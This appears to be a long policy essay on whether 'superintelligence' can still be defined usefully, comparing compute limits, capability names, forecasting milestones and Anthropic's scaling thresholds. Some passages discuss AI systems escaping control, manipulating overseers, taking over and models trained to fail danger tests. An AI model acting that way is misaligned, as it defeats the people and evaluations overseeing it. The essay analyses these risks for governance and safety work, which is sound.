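A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 shows how low the limit might have to be to prevent superintelligence. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level in the Senate bill and well below what the leading models of 2023 needed. The limit is this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take. It would therefore also forbid a great many models that are far from superintelligent.

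A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would then take about 10²⁶ in a little over two years, and a company could reach it without breaking the limit. A government can lower the limit every year, but then more and more people will own enough chips to exceed it. For this reason, the draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

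A limit on the computing used to train a model also leaves out the computing used to run it. A company can train a model below the limit and then run many copies of it, as OpenAI did when about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. The same limit would cover a very large weather model that could not deceive anybody.

Lawmakers could use tests instead. In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that set up a voluntary framework for AI developers. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, government agencies are to develop a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency will use to decide which new models count as "frontier". A test like this measures ability more directly than a count of operations does, and developers can't easily train a model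 to do well on questions they have never seen.

But a test can't be run until there is a model to test. The framework lets developers ask whether an unfinished model is likely to qualify, which helps, although the answer will be a guess if training has hardly begun. Secrecy would also be awkward in a ban with penalties, since a company could break the law with no way of knowing the threshold. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring a licence above some amount of computing and then testing the model at intervals during training.

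### Does the government's misuse count against the word?

Campaigners for a ban could give up the word "superintelligence". Officials and companies now use it in so many ways that an audience may not know which meaning a speaker intends. A pollster who asks people whether the government should ban superintelligence can no longer tell whether they are thinking of Wang's machine, Zuckerberg's glasses or the chatbot on their phone. Campaigners can also stop using the word without anyone's permission, but they can't make the White House use it differently.

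The confusion does little harm inside a statute, because courts apply the definition that the law contains, whatever the term means elsewhere. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would work equally well if it called its three characteristics "category X". Trump's order doesn't change existing statutes, so for now it doesn't stop Congress from giving "artificial superintelligence" its own meaning.

The confusion is a more serious problem in speeches and headlines, which have no room for a definition. But even there, the government's usage may not last. Congress and California are ignoring it, agencies apply it unevenly, and a later president could cancel it with a signature. People have used the older meaning for decades, and it appears in a best-selling book, in many companies' statements of what they are trying to build, and in the petition that Hinton and Bengio signed.

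Campaigners also have a particular reason to keep the term "superintelligence" when a government adopts it. Politico, which Political Wire quotes in *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), reported that the new name came "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump's remarks suggest that he mainly disliked the word "artificial", but the effect is the same whatever his motive. If critics abandoned their main term whenever a government attached it to something harmless, any government could disrupt a campaign against a technology by renaming the technology, and could then do the same with the critics' next term.

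Food labels suggest that successfully defending the meaning of "superintelligence" would require an enforced written standard. Advertisers have wanted to use both "organic" and "natural" loosely. In the United States, Congress passed a law on "organic" in 1990, and farms that use the label must now meet a written standard and undergo inspections. "Natural" has no comparable standard, and shoppers can infer very little from it despite its older and better meaning.

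"Superintelligence" is currently closer to "natural" than to "organic". Campaigners can help a little by defining the word whenever they use it, as the Statement's introduction does, but only a law or a widely accepted standard could fix its meaning as the organic rules did. Kratsios's proposal therefore matters more than the websites. If Congress made "Super Intelligence" the statutory name for all AI, lawmakers who wanted to ban something narrower would be wise to use another term.

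## Repairs that keep the word

People who still want the word "superintelligence" for talking about dangerous AI can decide how to use it, whatever governments and companies do with it. The easiest option is to keep using it loosely and stop expecting it to settle questions.

### Leaving it vague

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, made a good case for this in a 2026 essay that mostly attacks the term "AGI". Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", meaning a spread of related ideas with no single definition at the centre. Love and justice are fuzzy too, but people can use those words as long as listeners know roughly what the speaker means. When researchers coined "AGI" in the early 2000s, each AI system did one job, such as reading postcodes or catching card fraud. Every definition of AGI was far off in the same direction, so nobody had to choose between them until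 the field got closer.

AI's abilities have since advanced unevenly, so the best systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If those abilities had all risen together, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a machine would have met every definition at about the same time. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means an existing OpenAI model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

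Toner would drop "AGI" but keep "superintelligence" for one purpose, to say that AI can still improve a lot. "Superintelligence" is also vague, but Toner thinks it is still far enough beyond today's systems to indicate a direction of progress.

Toner explains in a footnote that "far" means unlike today's AI, not distant in time, so forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon don't refute the claim. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and they could be right even if the models of 2026 are nothing like it. Toner's claim would be weaker if existing models already met some definitions of superintelligence but failed others badly, because that is what went wrong with the concept of AGI.

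As of late 2026, the best models have a fair claim to meeting Bostrom's loosest wording, "many very general cognitive domains", but clearly fail Good's definition. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set their official bar for superintelligence above tens of thousands of experts, yet even they remark that a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would "arguably" also be a form of superintelligence.

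One can defend the vague word by ignoring its weak definitions. *monday ai radar 18*, a round-up of AI news from when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was new, does this for AGI, which it considers a useful anchor even though the meaning has drifted. It reports that the writer Benjamin Todd collected four of the most useful definitions and found that current AI met none of them. Current AI still falls just as clearly short of Good's definition of superintelligence and DeepMind's main one. Writers can keep using the word if they can rely on their audience to have those definitions in mind.

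One reader of Toner's essay had already seen misleading definitions of superintelligence starting to spread. The reader blamed people who find it useful to announce that AI has reached an impressive goal and who change the goal to fit. Toner pictures superintelligence as a cloud that stays in place while machines move towards it, but people can also loosen the definition to bring it closer to what machines already do.

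The use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI spread quickly in October 2026. Pearl (2026), in *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'*, observes that a month earlier nobody doing serious work in AI would have called AI and superintelligence the same concept. Then Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, declared that the era of Super Intelligence had come and renamed a product from AIForce to SIForce. Jeff Bezos approved of "SI" on the grounds that nobody wants an artificial sweetener. 문 (2026), in the Korean news report *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, adds that SpaceX replaced "AI" with "SI" in its quarterly report and that Microsoft used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders. Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI" in their results, and by mid-October Altman had not publicly used the new phrase.

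The vague word still works where a speaker has time to add "and I mean far beyond anything we have now", but the addition then conveys most of the meaning. Toner offers "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" as an alternative. That phrase won't go out of date, because "today" refers to whenever it is used, but for the same reason it would be useless in a pledge. A company that promised never to build AI far more capable than today's could reach any level by taking small steps. When someone predicts a particular change, Toner recommends naming the milestone that will cause it.

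### Splitting by strength

Some writers on AI safety propose adding an adjective to the word. They reserve "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole, and use "moderate superintelligence" for AI that is smarter than people, but by much less. People would stand a chance against the overwhelming kind only if they had become vastly more capable too, perhaps by enhancing their own minds or by having carefully controlled AI guard the whole planet.

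This deals with part of Barnett's complaint that one word covers both GPT-8 and a computer the size of Jupiter. It is also fruitful, because the two kinds of system require different precautions. If an overwhelming system's goals differed slightly from ours, it would pursue the difference to an extreme and nobody could correct it, so developers would have to get the goals right before switching it on. A moderate system might work safely under supervision, and its dangers are slower. A company could run a great many copies, none threatening by itself, that remained very useful while steering decisions to gain more and more influence. The copies could also build an overwhelming system.

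The split may also end some arguments. Suppose one person says humanity could survive superintelligence and another says it couldn't. If the first is picturing a moderate system and the second an overwhelming one, they may agree about both systems.

Distinguishing moderate from overwhelming superintelligence adds little precision. The line between them is as blurred as the old line between human and superhuman, and it depends on whether copies are counted separately or together. If a million copies of a moderate system carry out a single plan, they are better compared as a group with humanity than one at a time. An inspector who tested one copy could correctly certify it as moderate and still misjudge the danger posed by all of them.

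Critics of the proposal also point out that "overwhelming" partly describes the defenders, since the same army can overwhelm a village and fail to take a city. Supporters agree and consider this an advantage. They want to prevent people from being overwhelmed, and people can do that by building weaker AI or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm.

The critics answer that anyone planning precautions needs to know which of these they are dealing with. They think controlling an AI would be basically hopeless at some level of ability, and they want a name for that level. People who have learned to watch for "overwhelming superintelligence" might miss a weaker AI that could take over a badly defended world. People could also control some AIs that could build one people couldn't control. The important precaution with these is to keep them away from the chips and money they would need to build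 it.

The critics seem right about the wording. It would be clearer to report separately how capable the system is and how well people could resist it. Someone who wanted to say both could still write "an overwhelming, superintelligent AI", with a comma.

### Defending the word or letting it go

The same proposal started an argument about whether to defend the plain word "superintelligence". Its defenders say the word already has an established meaning. Until recently, hardly anyone used it for a machine that beats most people at some tasks, and nobody thought IBM's Deep Blue was a superintelligence because it won at chess. They take "super" to mean far beyond human ability, as in Superman, who is much more than slightly stronger than the strongest man. They accept extra words for finer distinctions, such as "hyperintelligence" for the upper range, but they don't want to give up a good word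 because people on social media misuse it. A group that does this repeatedly, they argue, will end up with a vocabulary that no outsider can follow.

Those who would discard the word think that defending it is endless work. Advertisers want it for something else, and safety researchers may too, since most of them may soon be studying systems that are somewhat superhuman and somewhat general, and will need a name for them. A colleague who insists that "superintelligence" means only the overwhelming kind will spend a lot of time correcting people who have done nothing wrong. On this view, anyone with an exact concept to protect should give it a clumsy name that nobody else will want to use.

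Medicine suggests that clumsy names can work. "Myocardial infarction" has stayed exact partly because it is too awkward for casual use, whereas people often say that traffic nearly gave them a heart attack. Doctors still say "heart attack" to patients, who have to understand them. Campaigners could likewise use the clumsy term among themselves and the plain word, with a definition, in a petition.

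"Overwhelming superintelligence" would probably keep its meaning, since no company will want to market its assistant as overwhelming. "Moderate superintelligence" is more vulnerable because it would appeal to marketers. It suggests a machine that is brilliant but sensible, even though it could refer to one more intelligent than any living person. Headline writers also tend to drop adjectives, so most readers would see a proposal to ban overwhelming superintelligence described as a proposal to ban superintelligence.

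### Splitting by source

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence by the source of its advantage. The definitions in the table follow the EA Forum's reference pages *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*. The examples are invented.

| Form | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does what a human mind can do, but much faster | One ordinary chemist's mind, running 100 times faster |
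| Collective | Many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields | Ten million ordinary chemists who share every result at once |
| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind | One mind at ordinary speed, with ideas no chemist would have had |

Speed is the easiest to reason about. A human-level mind running 100 times faster than ours does a century's thinking in a year. If it runs for all 8,760 hours of that year, it gets 876,000 hours of thinking, which a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 438 years to match.

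To show what living beside such minds might be like, *the future will be weirder than that* imagines someone in England for whom the five centuries from 1520 feel like five years. Henry VIII breaks with Rome in February, the monasteries are gone by March, and the Spanish Armada sails in September.

Bostrom's own examples are more extreme. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right, since a thousand years divided by a million is 8.8 hours. (Bostrom is less careful about a dropped teacup, which the 10,000-times mind supposedly watches fall for several hours. A cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, so the wait would feel like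 an hour and a quarter.)

Faster thinking doesn't speed up everything else. Suppose a project takes a person ten years, and one of those years goes on waiting for laboratory results. A mind running 100 times faster finishes the nine years of thinking in about 33 days but still waits a year for the laboratory. It takes 1.09 years in all, so it is about nine times as fast as the person. In general,

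speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s),

where w is the share of the original time spent waiting and s is how much faster the mind runs. With w at one tenth, no mind can finish more than ten times sooner, however fast it thinks.

Separating speed from quality helps in predicting what a system will do well and in planning how to supervise it. If speed is a system's only advantage, it should pull furthest ahead in work that needs little waiting, such as mathematics, and less far in testing medicines. In a year, a mind 100 times as fast as a person's could write as many plans as a person could in a century. If checking a plan takes a tenth as long as writing it, ten full-time reviewers could keep up. Extra reviewers would help much less with a system whose advantage was quality.

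One system may have all three advantages. A company that owns a fast model can copy it, and the copies may have better ideas together than any one of them would alone. Genewein and colleagues set their threshold at the level of large groups of experts, partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. That suits a definition concerned with results, since losing control to a million systems of ordinary ability leaves an overseer no better off than losing it to a single brilliant one.

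### Is it only better equipment?

More radical critics accept that machines could surpass people in speed and numbers, but argue that their intelligence could not be superior in quality. Researchers who predict superintelligence cite faster processing, bigger memories and instant sharing of knowledge, all of which these critics regard as equipment. In their view, intelligence is a fixed set of ways of making sense of things when information and resources are limited. People already have the whole set, so a machine could only use the same methods faster, more widely and with fewer mistakes. The accurate name would then be "super-equipped intelligence".

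Supporters of this view think such machines would be unsafe, because they expect familiar faults at enormous speed and scale. For example, HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, kills its crew after receiving orders it can't reconcile, which doesn't require genius. They argue that engineers can study such faults, whereas talk of incomprehensibly superior minds encourages people to give up.

In DeepMind's report, Genewein and colleagues list digital advantages that grow as computers improve: faster input and output, faster thinking, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying and shared experience. Advantages chosen this way will naturally all sound like equipment, so the list can't show that there are no others.

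The best answer to the equipment argument is that extra speed alone would not give a dog human insight. Vinge made this point in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, five years before Bostrom did, and added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up. So intelligence depends on more than equipment, and minds have already improved in kind at least once, between dogs and humans.

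Supporters of the equipment argument can say that it was the last one. They would then need a reason to think that evolution had stopped exactly at the top, but they mostly just challenge others to describe a way of thinking that people lack. This test is unfair because a dog couldn't describe what it was missing either.

People with similar basic mental abilities also differ in what they discover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that Ramanujan and Einstein made greater discoveries than graduate students who could calculate about as well. It also quotes a speculation that the human brain is so badly suited to philosophy that "our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs".

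Following a proof is much easier than finding one. This weakens the equipment side's argument that no gulf separates an expert from a motivated learner because the expert can explain anything to the learner, given enough time. A person with enough paper could even serve as the equipment, carrying out a superintelligence's whole program by hand without needing to understand any of it. At one step a second, that person would need about 32 million years to do what a chip running 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second.

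These arguments show only that the idea of a machine of superior quality makes sense, not that anyone will build one. A machine could also be dangerous without superior quality. Vinge also imagines a prisoner confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. After a few of those years, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to end in escape, without needing any ideas that the jailers couldn't have had. If both sides gave up the word "superintelligence", they would still disagree about whether people could understand a dangerous plan if they had long enough to study it. The answer matters only if the system has to wait while people study the plan.

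Bostrom's three terms work well in a book or paper that defines them, but would be easy to exploit elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, which is roughly how Bostrom illustrated a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. A company could therefore already market its chatbot as a speed superintelligence and cite his book. A company that rents out thousands of AI agents could claim collective superintelligence, and the quality label would also be open to misuse because advertisers have long used the word "quality" to sell products.

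## Replacements that name specific capabilities

A name for one worrying ability is less likely to be used in marketing than a name for exceptional general ability, and it gives evaluators a better idea of what to test. A company might like to call its chatbot a "speed superintelligence", but no company will want to announce that it has built "Pandemic AI". Some of the proposed replacements for "superintelligence" name dangerous skills, while others name milestones in AI's development, its effects on the world or its ability to learn.

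### Dangerous skills

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets aside the term "AGI" and names cyberattack, virology and autonomous AI research instead. AI that can hack or do expert virology would make it easier for a small group to cause a catastrophe. AI that can do AI research by itself could let one country pull so far ahead that its rivals felt they had to stop it.

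They still use "superintelligence" in its usual broad sense, though that sense is at least as vague as most definitions of AGI. The word describes where the competition between countries may be heading, so it doesn't need to be as specific as the three skills, which a government can guard against now. Toner uses broad and specific terms in much the same way.

Seven months later, Hendrycks helped to repair "AGI" after all. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They score AI systems on ten abilities worth 10% each, but warn that the total can mislead, because an AI could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories. They give separate names to some important kinds of AI, because these could arrive before or after AGI.

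| Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence |
| Recursive AI | Do all the work of AI research without people and so create markedly more advanced AI |
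| Replacement AI | Do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

Most of these names are more precise than "superintelligence", but some of the capabilities they describe would be much easier to test for than others. An evaluator can build a copy of a power company's network and let a model attack it. Nobody can responsibly finish the equivalent test for Pandemic AI, so evaluators have to rely on partial evidence, such as how well a model solves problems that come up in a virology laboratory.

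The definition of Pandemic AI also leaves out part of what people fear. In one common threat model, an AI gives expert help to a malicious person who lacks training. If the AI coached a novice through every step, it would be unclear whether the AI or the novice "produced" the pathogen. A company that used the term in its safety policy would have to say how much human help an AI can have and still qualify.

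### Milestones

Toner gives examples of milestones that people could name when they predict a sudden change. Fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI could dispense with people because it would no longer need them for its energy or chips. Toner also lists AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which would change how people ought to treat it. This last milestone isn't a capability, and a definition of superintelligence based on performance could never show whether a machine had reached it.

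Cotra gives the most detailed account of self-sufficient AI. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if the systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips from it, and construct buildings to house the chips. Eventually they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out.

This definition requires very broad abilities without listing them, since AI systems must be able to do whatever jobs keep the power on and the chip factories running. Whether they meet it depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the models are, because even a brilliant model couldn't maintain its own power supply without robots. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts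 this disagrees with her about something important.

In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee answers that it might never happen. They argue about what robots can do, whether automating the remaining jobs would be profitable, and how much factories depend on know-how that nobody has written down. Their disagreement doesn't depend on the meaning of "superintelligence" or "AGI".

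Self-sufficiency would come too late to serve as a warning, though. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over while still relying on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or threatening them. She uses the milestone mainly to work backwards to earlier signs. An AI that wanted to survive without people would need to take steps towards that, and its overseers could watch for those steps.

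The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defined a series of milestones that lead to superintelligence. The first is the Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Both definitions depend on what a well-informed company would choose, rather than on a list of tasks.

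The later milestones, from the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compare abilities directly. A Superintelligent AI Researcher exceeds a project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For superintelligence itself, suppose that m is the median professional's score, b is the best human's and a is the AI's. The AI must satisfy

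a − b ≥ 2 × (b − m)

at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, if a typical grandmaster has a rating of 2,500 and the best player has 2,850, the gap is 350 points, so superintelligent play begins at 3,550. This is a real improvement on "far better". But it works in chess because a gap of a given number of points means about the same chance of winning anywhere on the scale. Nobody has a scale like that for diplomacy.

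Defined milestones let forecasters see how wrong they were. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

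The update reports that all its forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic or on AI company staff's reports of their own productivity, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

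A well-defined milestone can still have a very uncertain date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter of the project's earlier model could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether AI time horizons grow faster than exponentially. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and could do so without changing what the milestone meant.

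### Effects

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids arguments over whether the AI is really intelligent, and it could cover many narrow systems working together. It is useful to people who need to plan for large changes in jobs or government. But an inspector can't test a model against it, because the effect depends on what everyone else does with the model. Such a change can also be hard to date even in hindsight, as historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution began.

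AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI changes an economy only when people adopt it widely, which takes decades. If so, the same model could transform a country that reorganises its factories around it and make little difference in one that doesn't. The delay is less reassuring about misuse, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic would be dangerous from its first day, long before its effects appeared in economic statistics.

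Toner suggests forecasting even more vivid effects, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such growth would be impossible to miss, so asking people whether they expect it is a good way to find out how extreme their expectations are, but nobody should wait for it before taking precautions.

"Takeover-capable AI" means AI that could seize control from people if it tried. This term is closer to what alignment researchers worry about, and of all the replacements, it probably comes nearest to the question people wanted to answer with "superintelligence".

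It is hard to say what counts as a takeover. An AI might control one country, or control every government while still depending on people to run the power stations. Cotra considered forecasting when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but found self-sufficient AI less confusing. Takeover capability is also hard to test, since nobody can stage a realistic attempt. Evaluators could test parts of one, such as copying a model's files to an outside computer, but would then have to judge whether success at those parts meant the AI could take over.

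### The ability to learn

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the discussion has focused too much on what AI can already do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people aren't general intelligences either, because evolution made them good at what they needed to survive. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but any good chess program beats him easily, and people call him good only because other humans are so bad at chess.

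They would replace the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an intelligence that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They argue that a checklist of skills would never be complete, but an evaluator can always time how long a system takes to learn something new.

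Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry. One of their reasons is the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method outperforms every other across all possible problems. The theorem is weak evidence about real AI, because the problems people care about have a lot in common, unlike a random sample of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

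Safety tests would be more useful if they also measured how quickly a model learns. Suppose two models fail the same virology test, but one could pass after an afternoon with some textbooks while the other would need months of retraining. Both would fall below a threshold based on present skill, although the first is much closer to being dangerous.

SAI is less successful as a replacement for "superintelligence". An evaluator still has to choose which tasks to time, and a system might learn a new board game in minutes and never learn to negotiate. There is no set speed at which a system qualifies. The paper's abstract requires SAI to surpass people at anything "important" that they can do, but its formal definition is much more demanding and covers "any task humans can do". Goldfeder and colleagues also admit that they haven't defined which tasks outside the human range are useful.

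### One threshold, from definition to precaution

A capability threshold states a level of a specific ability and a precaution required when a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for AI research, an ability that also appears in most of the lists above.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve.

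The difference could be large, because research also needs computers for experiments. If progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, for example, doubling their productivity would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. They would have to become four times as productive to reach the threshold.

Determining whether a model has crossed such a line is harder. An early version of Anthropic's policy used a benchmark of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The benchmark was easy to check but soon went out of date, since METR has measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. In 2025 Anthropic adopted a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but reported that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective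 judgements than it would like.

If a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that model below the threshold. This arrangement was sensible because it is much easier to show that one model is better than another than to show that a model can replace a junior researcher.

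Since version 3.0, Anthropic has written Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of those reports and must approve the reviewers.

METR's November estimate shows how close a verdict on the newer threshold might be. METR thought Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. If "before" means roughly 2018 to 2024, AI's own contribution of 1.7 falls just short of a doubling, and the uncertainty extends well above and below that. Two people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, but they would know what they disagreed about, and better measurements of AI progress could settle it.

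How much a threshold constrains a developer also depends on what the policy requires the developer to do about it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The April 2026 clarification says that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. That is a much weaker commitment than a requirement to pause, and defining the threshold more precisely wouldn't strengthen it.

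### How the candidates compare

The table shows how well each replacement meets the tests philosophers use for redesigned concepts. Continuity here means how well we can still use the replacement to answer the old question of whether a machine could outwit the people in charge of it.

| Candidate | Precision | Fruitfulness | Continuity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattack or virology | High once someone fixes the task and the human help allowed | High: points to particular defences | Low | Dangers from any other skill |
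| Automated AI research | Fairly high, though hard to measure near the line | High: warns of faster progress in other abilities | Medium | Misuse of weaker models |
| Self-sufficient AI | Fairly high | Medium: good for forecasts, late as an alarm | Medium | Takeover by AI that still needs people |
| TED-AI | Low: "virtually all" tasks | Medium: a shared target for forecasts | High | Systems with one dangerous skill |
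| Transformative AI | Low until afterwards | Medium: helps with economic planning | Low | Who or what controls the AI |
| Takeover-capable AI | Low | High if evaluators can test the parts of a takeover | Very high | Misuse and gradual loss of influence |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Low until someone chooses tasks and a speed | Medium: shows how soon a test result may expire | Low | People's defences |

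The most precise candidates tend to score worst on continuity. An evaluator can test whether a model can break into a copy of a bank's network, but the result is only weak evidence about whether the model could outwit its overseers in general. "Takeover-capable" scores well on continuity but is imprecise. Automated AI research is a reasonable compromise, because it is narrow enough to write into a policy and could quickly lead to most of the other abilities.

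### Abilities that nobody listed

A list of separate skills may make a model seem safer than it is, because a plan can combine them. Suppose a company regards a skill as dangerous once a model succeeds at it 95% of the time. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at breaking into networks, at deceiving staff and at avoiding detection would cross none of the thresholds. If success at each step is independent of the others, the model would still complete an operation that needs all three skills 73% of the time (0.9³). In three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

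Airport security once had a similar gap. Guards looked for weapons and explosives, but in 2006 British police uncovered a plot to carry liquid ingredients onto planes in drinks bottles and make bombs on board. Airports responded by restricting nearly all liquids, most of which are harmless.

Companies can likewise test whole operations as well as separate skills, and set some precautions for any model much more capable than the last one they studied. For example, Anthropic has promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This precaution applies even if no one guessed which new ability would matter.

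Unforeseen abilities are harder to deal with, since any list of routes to catastrophe may be incomplete. People can revise a list, as Anthropic did when it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, but only after someone notices a gap. A threshold for automated AI research can help, because reaching it would be a sign that new abilities of every kind may soon arrive faster than people can add them to the list.

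### Training to the test

AI companies, like schools, are tempted to teach to the test. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training models on questions much like those in the test. They recommend rewording the questions slightly, or asking similar ones, to see whether the score falls.

A company whose model is tested against a danger threshold would prefer a low score, because a high one means delay and expense. It could train the model to fail questions that resemble the official test while leaving the underlying skill intact. Outside evaluators can make this harder by keeping their questions secret and by testing a version of the model without that training.

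It also helps to define the threshold as an ability and treat tests only as evidence of it. Hendrycks and colleagues do this for AGI by specifying tasks and letting evaluators use the best tests available at the time, so passing a set of questions doesn't prove that a model has the ability. But someone then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which is how Anthropic ended up with more subjectivity than it wanted.

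An exact number avoids such judgements but can become useless. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" to keep powerful computers away from adversaries, and set the limit at 195 million theoretical operations a second. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* recounts that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and that it still became less and less effective. Officials could no longer use the number to tell which computers were powerful.

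### "Virtually all tasks" again

Some replacements for "superintelligence" still refer to all or nearly all tasks, which caused most of the trouble with the original term. TED-AI must match top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, Replacement AI must do "almost all" tasks, and SAI must be able to learn "any" task that people can do. Anyone who rejects "superintelligence" because nobody can list the tasks has the same reason to reject these terms.

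The AI Futures Project can reply that it defines its earlier milestones without the phrase, and that its model works best for those. The project describes the step from AI research skills to general ability as very rough. A forecaster can accept a rough final milestone because the forecast already has a wide margin of error, but a regulator who has to decide whether a company broke the law needs a more precise definition and should use one of the narrower terms.

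Cotra's more general solution is to describe the consequence that made the ability seem important. Phrases like "virtually all", she writes, "make people's eyes glaze over", and different people interpret them in very different ways. Self-sufficient AI might need to be good at almost everything, but nobody has to decide how much counts as "almost", because the test is whether the power stations would keep running.

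### Too many words

LawAI found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and people have coined more since. A reader who has just learned the difference between AGI and ASI may not want to learn TED-AI, SAI and SIAR as well. Specialists could end up unable to explain their worries to voters, and a campaign against "AI that crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold" would attract few people.

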